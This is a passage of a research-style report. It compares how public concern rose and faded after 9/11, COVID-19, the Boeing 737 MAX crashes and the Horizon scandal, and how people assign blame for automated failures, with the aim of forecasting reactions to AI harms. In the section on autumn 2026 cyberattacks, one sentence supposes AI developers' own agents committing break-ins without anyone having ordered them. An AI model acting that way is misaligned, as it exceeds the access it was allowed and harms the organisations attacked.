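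Salience rose temporarily after later attacks and attempted attacks. According to Gallup (2015), it reached 19% after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, 17% after the 2005 London bombings, and 8% in early 2010, after a passenger had failed to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit. Gallup observed in 2014 that each spike had been smaller than the one before. The Paris and San Bernardino attacks broke that pattern in December 2015, when salience reached 16%, but it fell to 9% within a month, as Riffkin (2016) reported in *Government, Economy Return as Most Important U.S. Problems*.

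Worry about terrorism followed a different path, falling from 59% to 43% within two weeks in October 2001 and to 35% by the end of November. (Gallup changed the wording from "a terrorist attack" to "terrorism" in early November, but most of the fall came before that.) Since then it has moved between 28% and 51% with no lasting decline, so most of the lasting drop happened in about eight weeks.

The estimate of how much of this worry 9/11 created is less certain than it looks, because the 24% baseline comes from a single poll in a quiet year. Gallup's five readings between 1995 and 2000 averaged about 34%. With that baseline, the share of the increase that remained after a year would be 0.16 rather than 0.4, and the 37% recorded in 2026 would be only slightly above the level before 9/11. But 34% may be too high, because pollsters in the 1990s tended to ask just after an attack, when worry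 was high, and some of those polls asked specifically about bombings like the one in Oklahoma City. The right baseline is probably between 24% and 34%.

The salience peak is also a narrow measure because it counts only people who answered "terrorism". When Gallup added those who mentioned fear of war, national security or the loss of freedoms, about three in four Americans named some aspect of terrorism that October.

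### Why did worry last after salience fell?

Fewer people named terrorism in reply to the open question about the country's top problem partly because they named other issues instead, first the war in Iraq from 2003 to early 2008 and then the economy. In August 2010, 1% of Americans called terrorism the top problem, but 75% told Gallup that it was extremely or very important to their vote. Gallup's Newport compared it to health care and education, which people consider important when asked about them.

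That explains the gap between the two series, but not why worry stopped falling. In a paper for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart collected dozens of poll trends on terrorism and were surprised by how flat most of them were. After 9/11, more than 70% of Americans thought another attack that would kill many people was likely soon, and more than 70% still thought so in late 2013. Yet Islamist terrorists had killed about six people a year in the United States since 2001. Mueller and Stewart put an American's annual chance of dying in a terrorist attack over that period at roughly one in 50 million.

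Worry moved with events, which suggests that people weren't just giving the answer they thought a pollster expected. It fell to 28% in January 2004, a few weeks after American troops captured Saddam Hussein, and was back at 40% by February. The killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011 raised confidence in the government's efforts, but the gain disappeared within months.

Mueller and Stewart think the fear lasted mainly because of the kind of enemy. Americans saw Islamist terrorism as the work of a large, hidden, foreign conspiracy with agents at home, and it is very hard to prove that such a conspiracy no longer exists. A government can close a reactor, and Japan's surrender ended the fear that had begun at Pearl Harbor, but there was no comparable way to end the fear of Islamist terrorism.

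Mueller and Stewart's best evidence is an older fear of the same type, the fear of domestic communists. In 1954 about 40% of Americans thought communists inside the United States were a great or very great danger. That figure barely fell over the next ten years and was still 30% in the mid-1970s, when the press had stopped writing about domestic communists. So concern about a hidden enemy can apparently last for two decades without reminders. But Mueller and Stewart fitted this explanation afterwards to very few cases, and nobody measured beforehand how "spooky", to use their word, the enemy seemed.

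A recent poll makes the foreign part of the explanation look weaker. A Reuters/Ipsos survey in August 2026, reported in The Standard's *25 years after 911 Americans fear domestic extremists more than foreign attacks* (2026), found that 33% of Americans considered domestic terrorism the biggest threat to ordinary people's safety, against 20% for foreign terrorism. In 2013, foreign terrorism led by 28% to 21%. Worry about becoming a victim has hardly changed since 2011, so either people's fear shifted from foreign to domestic terrorists or their answers now reflect a general fear of violence. In both polls, more people chose random acts such as mass shootings than either kind of terrorism.

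After an attack, people also tend to concentrate on how terrible another would be and hardly consider how unlikely it is. Psychologists call this "probability neglect", and the risk researcher William Burns applied it to terrorism in Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009). It helps explain why years without a major attack were so little comfort. But it would apply just as well to reactor accidents, so it can't explain a difference between attacks and accidents.

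### Institutions and leaders

An attack gives a government a reason to set up permanent bodies to watch for the next one. The United States created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, and the increase in domestic security spending since 9/11 has totaled well over a trillion dollars. By watching for plots, the authorities uncovered more than a hundred small cases in the decade and a half after 9/11. Most were amateurish, but Mueller and Stewart suspect that the steady run of arrests "kept the pot boiling". News reports focused on what the plotters hoped to destroy, which was usually far beyond their abilities. An accident doesn't lead to a similar run of new cases, because investigators close their inquiry when they find the cause.

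Despite this spending, Americans became less confident that the government could protect them from terrorism. The share with at least a fair amount of confidence was 88% just after 9/11, 75% in 2011 and 55% in 2026. Gallup's *Majority in U.S. Still Say 9/11 Permanently Altered How People Live* (2026) attributes much of the recent decline to partisanship, because supporters of the party out of power now have very little confidence in whoever is in office.

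Politicians can also benefit from public vigilance. In 2008, voters preferred John McCain to Barack Obama on terrorism by 17 points (Gallup, 2008). But only 2% of Americans named terrorism as the top problem that August, and McCain lost. An advantage on an issue helps a candidate little when few people vote on it. The candidate therefore has a motive to talk about the issue, but voters may not pay attention.

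Officials did give alarming warnings. For example, the Department of Homeland Security told Americans in its first strategy document that terrorists could strike "at any place, at any time, and with virtually any weapon" (quoted in Mueller, Cato Unbound, 2009). But in the later paper, Mueller and Stewart argue that leaders were mostly following public fear rather than creating it. Explicit predictions of an imminent large attack became rare over the years, yet public worry did not fall. This is fairly good evidence that warnings did not sustain the worry, though they may well have helped to establish it in 2001 and 2002.

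### Experiments that vary intent

Experimenters can isolate the effect of intent by describing the same harm twice and changing only whether someone meant it. Polls taken after real attacks can't separate the effect of intent from the effects of the attack's other features.

The psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske studied 80 people and found that those who read that a harm was intentional judged it 39% larger, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, they suggest that policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing murders and terrorist attacks, compared with problems such as malnutrition, because intent makes the damage seem greater.

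*The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* found a similar effect in roughly 165 people, including judges and attorneys, who rated how harmful an action was on a scale from 1 to 9. People rated intentional harms as much worse than accidental ones, even though both covered the same range of severity. The effect size (eta squared) was 0.51, meaning that intent accounted for about half of the relevant variation in ratings, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Judges and attorneys rated accidental harms more leniently than other people did, but rated intentional harms just as severely. Some of the effect may come from the question's wording, since a person who calls an *action* "very harmful" may partly mean that it was wicked.

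In Burns and Slovic's experiment, reported in *Predicting and modelling public response to a terrorist strike*, students in San Diego County read about an imaginary disaster at a local theme park. The sixteen versions varied whether it was terrorism, whether it involved an explosion or an infectious disease, who the victims were, and whether 0, 15 or 495 people were hurt or killed. The students' reactions depended most on whether the event was terrorism and whether it was an explosion or a disease. Suicide attacks, negligence, motive and the type of victim came next, and the number of casualties made little difference.

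Motive, which included the distinction between an accident and an ordinary crime, had less influence than terrorism did. So a deliberate act may not be enough to produce the reaction people have to terrorists.

None of these experiments followed anybody's feelings over time. Burns and Slovic (2008), in *The Diffusion of Fear*, tried to fill that gap with a computer model of a city of one million adults, in which 500 people die at the theme park. Investigators and television crews respond to the event, residents hear about it and frighten each other, and community groups gradually calm them down. The model produced these levels of fear after two months:

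- 44% of adults after an anthrax attack
- 24% after a terrorist bomb
- 20% after an accidental propane explosion

The bomb was only 4 points above the propane tank accident, while the two deliberate attacks, anthrax and the bomb, differed by 20. Burns and Slovic attribute most of the 20-point difference to the length of the investigation, which they set at 60 days for anthrax, 30 for the bomb and 10 for the propane tank. The speed of the community's response mattered even more. When help took an average of one day to arrive after the anthrax attack, 20% of people were afraid two months later, compared with 62% when it took five days.

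These results come from a model, and several of its assumptions presuppose the answer. Burns and Slovic assigned each event a "risk signal" (1 for anthrax, 0.8 for the bomb and 0.3 for the accident), based partly on their surveys and partly on conversations with emergency workers. They also assumed that people become frightened faster than they calm down. They were encouraged that the 44% matched a national survey taken two months after 9/11, but they acknowledge that the survey may have measured a different kind of fear. One plausible idea from the model, which can be tested elsewhere, is that an attack may cause longer-lasting fear largely because it takes longer to find out who did it and whether they have finished.

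### Attacks that faded

In April 1995 Timothy McVeigh bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. Only 9/11 was clearly a worse terrorist attack in American history. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing, 42% of Americans were worried about becoming a victim of terrorism. By 2000, 24% were.

The 1970s are an even stronger counterexample. Terrorists carried out 60 to 70 attacks a year on American soil, mostly bombings, and killed 72 people in all, but the decade left little lasting anxiety. The low toll could explain this, but it can't explain the similar reaction to Oklahoma City, where the toll was not low. Mueller and Stewart attribute both cases to the attacks being domestic, without a foreign conspiracy behind them.

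A simpler explanation may be that people stay worried while they believe that whatever caused the harm still exists. The police had McVeigh in custody on the day of the bombing, and he had acted with very few accomplices. Once Americans understood that, they had less reason to expect another attack from the same source. Al-Qaeda's leader, by contrast, stayed free for almost ten years. Deliberate attacks often leave people believing that the threat remains, but accidents can too, for instance in somebody who lives beside a reactor like the one that failed.

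Intent also changes what people think the danger is. After Chernobyl, people could conclude that engineers did not fully control nuclear reactors. The 9/11 hijackers used airliners as weapons, but few people concluded that airliners were a bad technology. Gallup's *Terrorism*, a collection of its polls, reports that 43% of Americans said they were less willing to fly in the week of the attacks, 33% a year later, and 24% in 2011. But they were afraid of who might be on board. The government responded mainly by screening passengers and pursuing al-Qaeda, and nobody seriously proposed to stop building large aircraft.

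This weakens the case for expecting an attack with AI to turn the public against AI. Malice makes the harm feel worse, but it also gives people someone to blame other than the technology. The evidence that blame shifts this way comes from cases like this one rather than from experiments, and aviation had decades of familiar, mostly safe use behind it, which AI does not.

### Is AI misuse an AI problem or a crime problem?

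Americans already worry more about people who misuse AI than about AI that acts on its own. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The poll followed a run of warnings about rogue agents, so news coverage had, if anything, favoured the second answer. On a separate question, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Respondents did not have to choose between misuse and extinction, so we don't know from this poll which frightens them more.

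Fear of misuse did not lead people to excuse the companies that make AI. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted to require developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. People can evidently blame a criminal for misusing AI and still want rules for its developers. But they were not answering about a particular attack, and they might divide the blame differently if there were an actual culprit.

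The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 offer a rough test of whether deliberate attacks hold attention longer than accidents. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, *Newsweek* reported.

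British officials have mostly described this as an old problem moving faster. The NCSC said that attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses. Three weeks earlier, its chief executive, Richard Horne, had made the same point in Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), saying that the danger came from flaws that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find at enormous scale. The agency considers AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want (NCSC, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026) and blames organisations that bought "tech on the cheap" (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026). Officials hold criminals, hostile states and careless IT departments responsible and hardly mention AI developers, although the agency does cite cheap, capable open models as one reason the attacks have become easier.

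The public will probably take a similar view. Americans saw hacking as a grave danger well before AI agents were good at it. Between 2016 and 2024, 73% to 84% told Gallup that cyberterrorism was a critical threat to the country's vital interests, and from 2018 on it ranked above international terrorism in every year Gallup asked about both. People who already fear hackers can see an AI-assisted break-in as more hacking, without changing their minds about AI. The figure also has little room to rise, so a poll on cyberterrorism could miss a change in how people see AI. A better test would be to ask victims of a known attack, or people who had read about one, how responsible the model's developer was.

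The people behind these attacks often remain unidentified and can strike again, which also helped fear of terrorism to last. But the attacks happen as a growing number of breaches at many different organisations, with no single, shared moment like 9/11. If concern about them does last for years, it may well be about criminals and foreign governments. Break-ins by AI developers' own agents would be harder to blame on them, because no criminal would have ordered the break-ins.

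## What did COVID-19 do to concern about future pandemics?

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, several hundred times as many people as the 9/11 attacks. Yet within two years hardly any Americans named the virus as the country's main problem, which suggests that even a very large catastrophe doesn't guarantee lasting concern. Most Americans still say they worry about another pandemic when pollsters ask, but there are no good measurements of that worry from before 2020, so it is hard to tell how much of it COVID-19 created.

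### The rise and fall in the polls

In April 2020, 45% of Americans named the coronavirus as the country's most important problem, one of the highest figures for any issue since Gallup began asking the question, according to its *Sharply Fewer in U.S. Cite COVID-19 as Nation's Top Problem* (2021).

| When | Name COVID-19 or disease as the top problem (Gallup) | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 45% | First wave |
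| April 2021 | 20% | Vaccine rollout |
| June 2021 | 8% | Cases and deaths at a low point |
| July 2021 | 12% | Delta variant spreading |
| January 2022 | 20% | Omicron wave |
| March 2022 | 3% | Omicron receding, war in Ukraine, high inflation |
| September 2026 | under 0.5% | Large Ebola outbreak in central Africa |

If we take the level before the pandemic as zero, 44% of the concern remained after a year, almost the same share as for terrorism a year after 9/11. But this comparison makes concern about COVID-19 look more lasting than it was, because the attacks were over in a morning, while the virus was still killing thousands of Americans a week in April 2021. By March 2022, the share had fallen to 7%.

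Concern also fell outside the United States. Ipsos asks people in more than two dozen countries to pick the three most worrying issues from a list. Trade Magazin's *People fear inflation the most, globally* (2022) reports that 63% picked the coronavirus in April 2020 and 12% did in June 2022. Ipsos' *What Worries the World?* (2023) put the share at 4% in December 2023, when the coronavirus ranked 17th of 18 worries, ahead of only access to credit. In Japan, the share fell from 33% in January 2023 to 5% that December.

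A new outbreak did not revive concern about pandemics either. In May 2026 health authorities confirmed an Ebola outbreak centred on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which by July was the third largest on record. In every Gallup *Most Important Problem* poll from May to September, less than 0.5% of respondents named cancer, diseases or viruses.

### Worry about the next pandemic

Concern about another pandemic looks very different from its salience. In February 2025, 58% of Americans told Gallup they were worried about another global pandemic in their lifetime, but only 21% were worried about catching COVID-19. In 2026, 72% were very or somewhat concerned about another pandemic, according to Research!America's *How concerned are you that there will be another pandemic* (2026). The two questions had different answer options, so the higher figure doesn't show that worry grew.

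We can't calculate what share of the concern caused by COVID-19 has lasted, because Gallup's tracking survey began in March 2020, when the pandemic had already started, and many people may have expected a pandemic before then. The worry is also fairly mild, since only 16% told Gallup they were "very worried". Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be worried about another pandemic (78% compared with 34%).

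### A crisis without a starting moment

COVID-19 fits the usual definition of a focusing event poorly. It was rare and harmful, but it was not sudden, and DeLeo and colleagues add that it struck the whole world rather than a definable place or group. Officials also knew about it before the public did, with American health agencies preparing in the first week of January 2020 while most Americans heard little about the virus until February or March.

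COVID-19 took over the agenda anyway. DeLeo and colleagues counted references to COVID-19, SARS, Ebola and two kinds of influenza in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* from 1995 to 2020, and compared them with the number of cases worldwide. Every additional 1.7 million COVID-19 cases went with about 70% more entries in the *Record* and over 300% more stories in the *Times*. Both figures are probably too low, because models of this type normally work in logarithms, in which case the first coefficient means that entries roughly doubled. About eight more human cases of avian influenza went with a 32% rise in entries in the *Record*. Congress evidently responds to what a disease might do as well as to what it has done, which is the idea behind signal value.

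DeLeo and colleagues therefore suggest that focusing events and slow-moving indicators, such as case counts, lie on a continuum. They sort crises by how fast the indicators build up and how long the effects last.

| Build-up | Duration | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Short | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s | Little attention from American policymakers |
| Gradual | Long | Avian influenza in the 2000s | Time to prepare in advance, for instance by revising vaccine liability law |
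| Rapid | Short | SARS in 2003, most natural disasters | A burst of attention, but little learning |
| Rapid | Long | COVID-19 | Several policy windows, used mostly for relief |

When a crisis develops quickly and lasts a long time, people stop following individual cases and start to see it as one event, noticing mainly milestones such as the 100,000th death. Policy windows open repeatedly, but legislators use them to address immediate suffering. Congress passed eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. The laws funded testing, care and economic support, but DeLeo and colleagues found nothing in them meant to prevent another pandemic.

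DeLeo and colleagues explain well why a long crisis can dominate politics without producing much prevention, but their account is less useful for predicting what remains afterwards. They thought Congress would probably reform public health once the pandemic receded, perhaps on the scale of the changes that followed 9/11.

### What happened to preparedness?

In December 2022, Congress created a White House office for pandemic policy and gave the Senate a vote on future directors of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but nothing comparable to the Department of Homeland Security followed. Congress last fully renewed the country's main preparedness law in 2019, before the pandemic, and has since extended most of its expiring provisions only through December 2026, according to McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman (2026), in *Ready or Not*, a report from the advocacy group Trust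 for America's Health. They trace the modern preparedness system partly to 9/11 and the anthrax letters of 2001. The letters, which killed five people, arguably did more to build that system than COVID-19 has.

From 2025, the Trump administration cut much of the funding introduced in response to the pandemic. It announced it would end more than $12 billion in pandemic-era health grants, but courts blocked this for the states that sued. It cancelled nearly $500 million in contracts for mRNA vaccines, the type behind several COVID-19 vaccines, and withdrew the United States from the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026. The CDC lost about a quarter of its civilian staff between the 2024 and 2026 fiscal years. The administration also proposed halving the agency's budget, but Congress refused and kept it roughly level at $9.2 billion. In October 2026, Faust expected Congress to reject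 deep cuts to the health department for a second year (*The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, 2026).

The permanent budgets mostly survived, even though almost no voters named disease as a top problem. This partly supports Downs's view that programmes outlast the public interest that created them, but a budget is less useful when the experts have left. Funding is also far below what officials think they need. In July 2026 federal agencies asked for $53.3 billion over three years to prepare for health emergencies, compared with about $20 billion if funding stays flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*.

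Internationally, the main result is a legally binding Pandemic Agreement, which WHO member states adopted in May 2025. It can't yet operate because they haven't agreed on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. African countries will not accept a system that guarantees access to their samples but makes sharing the benefits voluntary (Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026)). In September 2026, one of the agreement's negotiators warned that the talks could lose momentum (Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026)). Member states now aim to finish the annex by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

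### Why did attention fade?

The best-supported explanation is that the danger receded and other problems got worse. Worry about catching the virus averaged 53% between April and November 2020 and fell to 17% in June 2021, once most adults had received a vaccine. It rose again with new variants and then fell. Mentions of the virus as the top problem followed a similar path. Between January and March 2022, they fell by 17 points, while mentions of inflation rose from 8% to 17% and those of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine rose from almost nothing to 9%, according to Gallup's *Inflation Dominates Americans' Economic Concerns in March* (2022). That January, *Inflation up, virus down as priorities in US* (Weissert and Fingerhut, 2022) reported that the economy was already overshadowing the virus among voters' priorities.

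Fatigue is harder to establish. The share of Americans naming the coronavirus as the most important U.S. problem rose from 8% to 12% in a single month in 2021 (Gallup, *Coronavirus Ticks Up as Most Important U.S. Problem*, 2021) and was back at 20% by the following January. If people had simply tired of the subject, the share should have kept falling whatever the virus did. Fatigue may still be part of the reason each later peak was far below the first.

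Google searches for hurricanes provide some evidence of a broader kind of fatigue. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, published in 2026, argues that the flood of information, misinformation and partisan conflict around COVID-19 made later disasters less able to hold the public's attention. It compares a year of searches for each of 18 hurricanes, six from before the pandemic, six from during it and six from after it. Searches were significantly lower both during and after the pandemic. The drop during the pandemic could just mean that people were busy with the virus. The drop afterwards is harder to explain this way, because the virus was taking up less of people's attention by then.

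But six storms is a small sample, and one very destructive hurricane can change the average a lot. People may also have moved from Google to other sources of news. Even if the numbing is real, the study can't show whether information overload or political polarisation caused it. The study also measures attention to storms rather than concern about pandemics.

Partisanship affected who stayed worried. In November 2020, Gallup found that 81% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans named COVID-19 as the most urgent health problem. A year later the figures were 57% and 45%. Concern fell in both parties, but it fell more among Democrats, who had been more worried. American partisanship can't be the main reason for the decline, since concern also fell sharply in countries with different politics.

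Polarisation better explains why there is no shared demand for action. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 40% of Americans thought the government was less prepared for a pandemic than in 2020, up from 26% in January 2025. The figure rose by 40 points among Democrats, to 67%, but fell from 27% to 14% among Republicans. The government did make cuts to health agencies, but people seem to have judged them largely by who was making them. The parties also disagree about what to do. *How likely is a new pandemic in the future?* (Rascius, 2025) describes a 2025 poll in which 68% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans said that developing a vaccine should be the government's top priority in another pandemic.

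The other explanations are mostly conjecture. People who disagree about whether the virus came from an animal market or a laboratory will also disagree about what needs fixing, and this may have weakened the case for reform. But the disputed origin doesn't explain why salience rose and fell with infections. Another possible explanation is that the pandemic had no single moment or image, although terrorism had both and lost just as much salience in the first year. Their absence may have mattered more later, when there were no new waves to remind people.

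Many people were presumably glad to stop thinking about the pandemic, as Downs would have expected. But in February 2025, 41% of Americans told Gallup that it wasn't over, and 40% said their lives would never return to normal.

### Did concern change its object?

COVID-19 arguably had large and lasting effects that can't be measured by asking people to name the country's top problem. Scientists can now design vaccines much faster, and health agencies look for outbreaks by testing wastewater and sequencing genomes. There is also a Pandemic Agreement, though it is incomplete. Many Americans still see a need to prepare. In 2026, 55% said the administration and Congress were not doing enough to prepare, while 24% said they were (Research!America's *To the best of your knowledge, are the Trump administration and Congress* (2026)).

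Some of the concern may also have moved from the virus to the people and institutions that responded to it. *US Nationwide Polling* (2026), a February survey of 8,040 American adults, found that 55% were at least a little hesitant about vaccines. Side effects were the most common reason, but 37% chose distrust of drug companies. The United States had 2,285 measles cases in 2025, the most since 1991, mainly in communities where few people were vaccinated. Vaccine hesitancy is much older than COVID-19, and a single survey can't show how much the pandemic added. Still, this possible shift in concern seems the most important objection to the claim that people just lost interest, because a catastrophe can leave people worried for years and also make them less willing to accept protection from the next one.

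### Slow, worldwide harms from AI

A gradual harm from AI, such as steady job losses across many countries, would probably hold attention while it was visibly hurting people. COVID-19 suggests that governments would focus mostly on relief during that time, and that salience would collapse once the harm eased or another problem became more urgent. In Gallup's September 2026 poll, only about 1% of Americans named advances in computers and technology as the country's top problem, so the salience of AI is already far below the concern that Quinnipiac found. The main reason to doubt the parallel is that COVID-19 became much less dangerous within two years. Workers who permanently lost their jobs would have no equivalent of the vaccine, so the issue could stay salient for much longer.

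## Who is blamed when software contributes to a disaster?

A disaster can involve AI without making people worry about AI if they decide that something else caused it. The public usually attributes a disaster to one or more of four targets, and each attribution tends to have different consequences.

| Target of blame | What tends to follow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Dismissal or prosecution | British sub-postmasters, whom courts convicted because of faulty accounting software |
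| The company | Lawsuits, fines, a new chief executive | Boeing, after two 737 MAX crashes |
| The regulator | New rules for one product or industry | The American law on aircraft certification that followed those crashes |
| The technology as a kind | Fear of the whole field, whoever the maker is | Nuclear power after Chernobyl |

When software contributes to a disaster, people can blame the operators, the company or software in general, but only blaming software in general shows concern about a technology. People can blame several targets at once, and blame often moves as evidence comes out. In the Boeing and Post Office cases, it moved from operators to companies, within months at Boeing and over two decades at the Post Office, but never spread to software in general.

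### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights a sensor gave false readings, and flight-control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals.

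After the first crash, suspicion fell mostly on the airline and its crew. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and another crew had survived the same fault on the same plane the day before. Boeing stressed maintenance and pilot procedures when Indonesian investigators published their preliminary report that November. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the MAX keep flying. A few weeks later, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

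The second crash made it hard to keep blaming Lion Air, because the same new model had failed in the same way for another airline in another country. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA did so two days after that. Blame had moved from the crew to the manufacturer in less than five months. It soon spread to the FAA, as reporters found that the agency had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees. Boeing dismissed its chief executive that December. A congressional committee faulted both the company and the FAA in September 2020, and Congress tightened the certification rules before the end of the year.

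Some of the blame then went back to individuals. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA, and the settlement attributed the deception to two former technical pilots. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

Fear of automation hardly spread beyond the 737 MAX. American air travel set a record in 2019, and nobody influential proposed taking the computers out of airliners. The lasting concern was about Boeing. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, much of the coverage treated it as part of the same problem, although the cause was missing bolts, not software. People seem to count a later event as a repeat if it involves whatever they blamed for the first. Any reactor accident could remind people of Chernobyl, but it took another failure at Boeing to remind them of the MAX crashes.

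### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office began giving its branches an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu. It sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The self-employed sub-postmasters who ran the branches were contractually liable for shortfalls, and many paid with their own money. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office brought itself. Some went to prison, and the public inquiry later heard that at least 13 people may have killed themselves.

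| Date | Event | Who was getting the blame |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2015 | Prosecutions based on Horizon data | Sub-postmasters |
| May 2009 | *Computer Weekly* publishes seven sub-postmasters' stories | Still sub-postmasters, for nearly everyone |
| December 2019 | The High Court finds that Horizon's bugs could cause shortfalls | The Post Office and Fujitsu, among those following the case |
| April 2021 | The Court of Appeal quashes 39 convictions | The same |
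| January 2024 | ITV broadcasts *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* | The Post Office, Fujitsu and ministers, among the general public |

The four-part drama ran on consecutive nights from 1 January 2024. Six days after the last episode, the prime minister promised a law to quash the convictions wholesale, and Parliament passed it in May. More than a million people signed a petition demanding that the Post Office's former chief executive, Paula Vennells, be stripped of an honour, and she gave it up.

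Journalists had been telling the same story for almost fifteen years, in *Computer Weekly*, *Private Eye*, a BBC documentary and elsewhere. They had less effect partly because the harm did not happen on a single date. Each shortfall came up in a different village, and the Post Office's helpline told many callers that nobody else was having the problem. Horizon therefore lacked the moment of shared discovery that Birkland's definition requires. The drama provided that moment, because millions of people watched it in the same week and members of Parliament knew that their constituents had seen it. The drama also followed a handful of likeable people instead of explaining defects in an accounting system.

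It is unfair to compare the television drama's effect with that of newspaper coverage, because the drama came after the courts had settled the facts. Earlier reporting had helped to bring the sub-postmasters together, which made the court case possible. A drama made in 2010 would have had to side with people convicted of theft against one of the country's most trusted institutions, and broadcasters might well have refused it. By 2024 a public inquiry was already taking evidence, an election was due within about a year, and the main remedy was simple. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal and the politics were nearly ready, and the drama made the problem impossible to put off.

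Even then, few people concluded that computers in general were untrustworthy. For years, courts in England had presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone showed otherwise, which made it much harder for sub-postmasters to defend themselves. The government didn't ask for evidence about changing that presumption until January 2025, a year after the drama.

### The moral crumple zone

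In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the human nearest to an automated system often absorbs the blame when it fails, despite having had only limited control over what it did. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The Lion Air crew and the sub-postmasters were blamed in this way.

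At Three Mile Island, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 fell into the Atlantic with 228 people on board after ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. American reporters concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Further down in their stories, they mentioned that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet the ones on this plane.

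Elish doesn't think that operators are always blamed. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six known patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and people blamed the machine and its manufacturer rather than the technicians. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't see the fault, and that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the cause. On this account, operators are most at risk of blame right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone knows much.

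The Horizon case suggests that time alone doesn't protect operators from blame. The sub-postmasters couldn't see the fault either, and they took the blame for twenty years. The difference from the Therac-25 case may be who held the evidence. The Therac-25's victims had radiation burns, while the only sign of a shortfall was a number that Horizon had produced. The Post Office controlled the records, investigated the cases and brought the prosecutions.

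A technology can lose public support even when the press blames its operators, as nuclear power did after Three Mile Island. People can reasonably blame an operator and also distrust a machine that is safe only if its operator makes no mistakes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that AI companies are now setting up in advance "crumple zones" (people who absorb the blame when a system fails), because a "human in the loop" who must approve the system's output also takes on the liability for it.

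### What the experiments found

In the best-known experiments, Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) asked people to imagine a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a standby driver whose job was to step in, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. When only one driver had made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, whether human or machine, but when both had, participants blamed the human more.

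That gap varied widely. It was about 17 points in the first two studies, 4 points when drivers had to choose between killing one person and killing five, and 11 points when the story looked like a newspaper article. In the last study, which used the newspaper format with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, it was under 3 points. The direction was consistent, but the result from the general public was close to an even split. Awad and colleagues warned that the public might underreact to faulty automation, but the small gap in their representative sample weakens that warning.

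The more useful finding may be that people blame the machine less when a human is supervising it. A fully automated car got a blame score of 76, but the car's score for the same failure fell to 60 when a person was supervising.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people make allowances for how hard it is to supervise an automated car. 250 participants read a story in which a car drove itself for a long time and then suddenly asked the driver to take over, and the driver failed. In some versions the driver had been reading the news, and in others just daydreaming. Participants understood that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they still rated the driver's responsibility 56 points higher than the manufacturer's and 65 points higher than the car's. Drivers who had been daydreaming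 got about as much blame as those who had been reading.

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Peng Liu and colleagues found that people assigned more blame when automation had caused a crash than when a human driver had, and judged the same crash more severe (Society for Risk Analysis, *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, 2021). In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, when a car's AI assistant was switched on, participants held the driver moderately less responsible for a crash and the assistant much more responsible.

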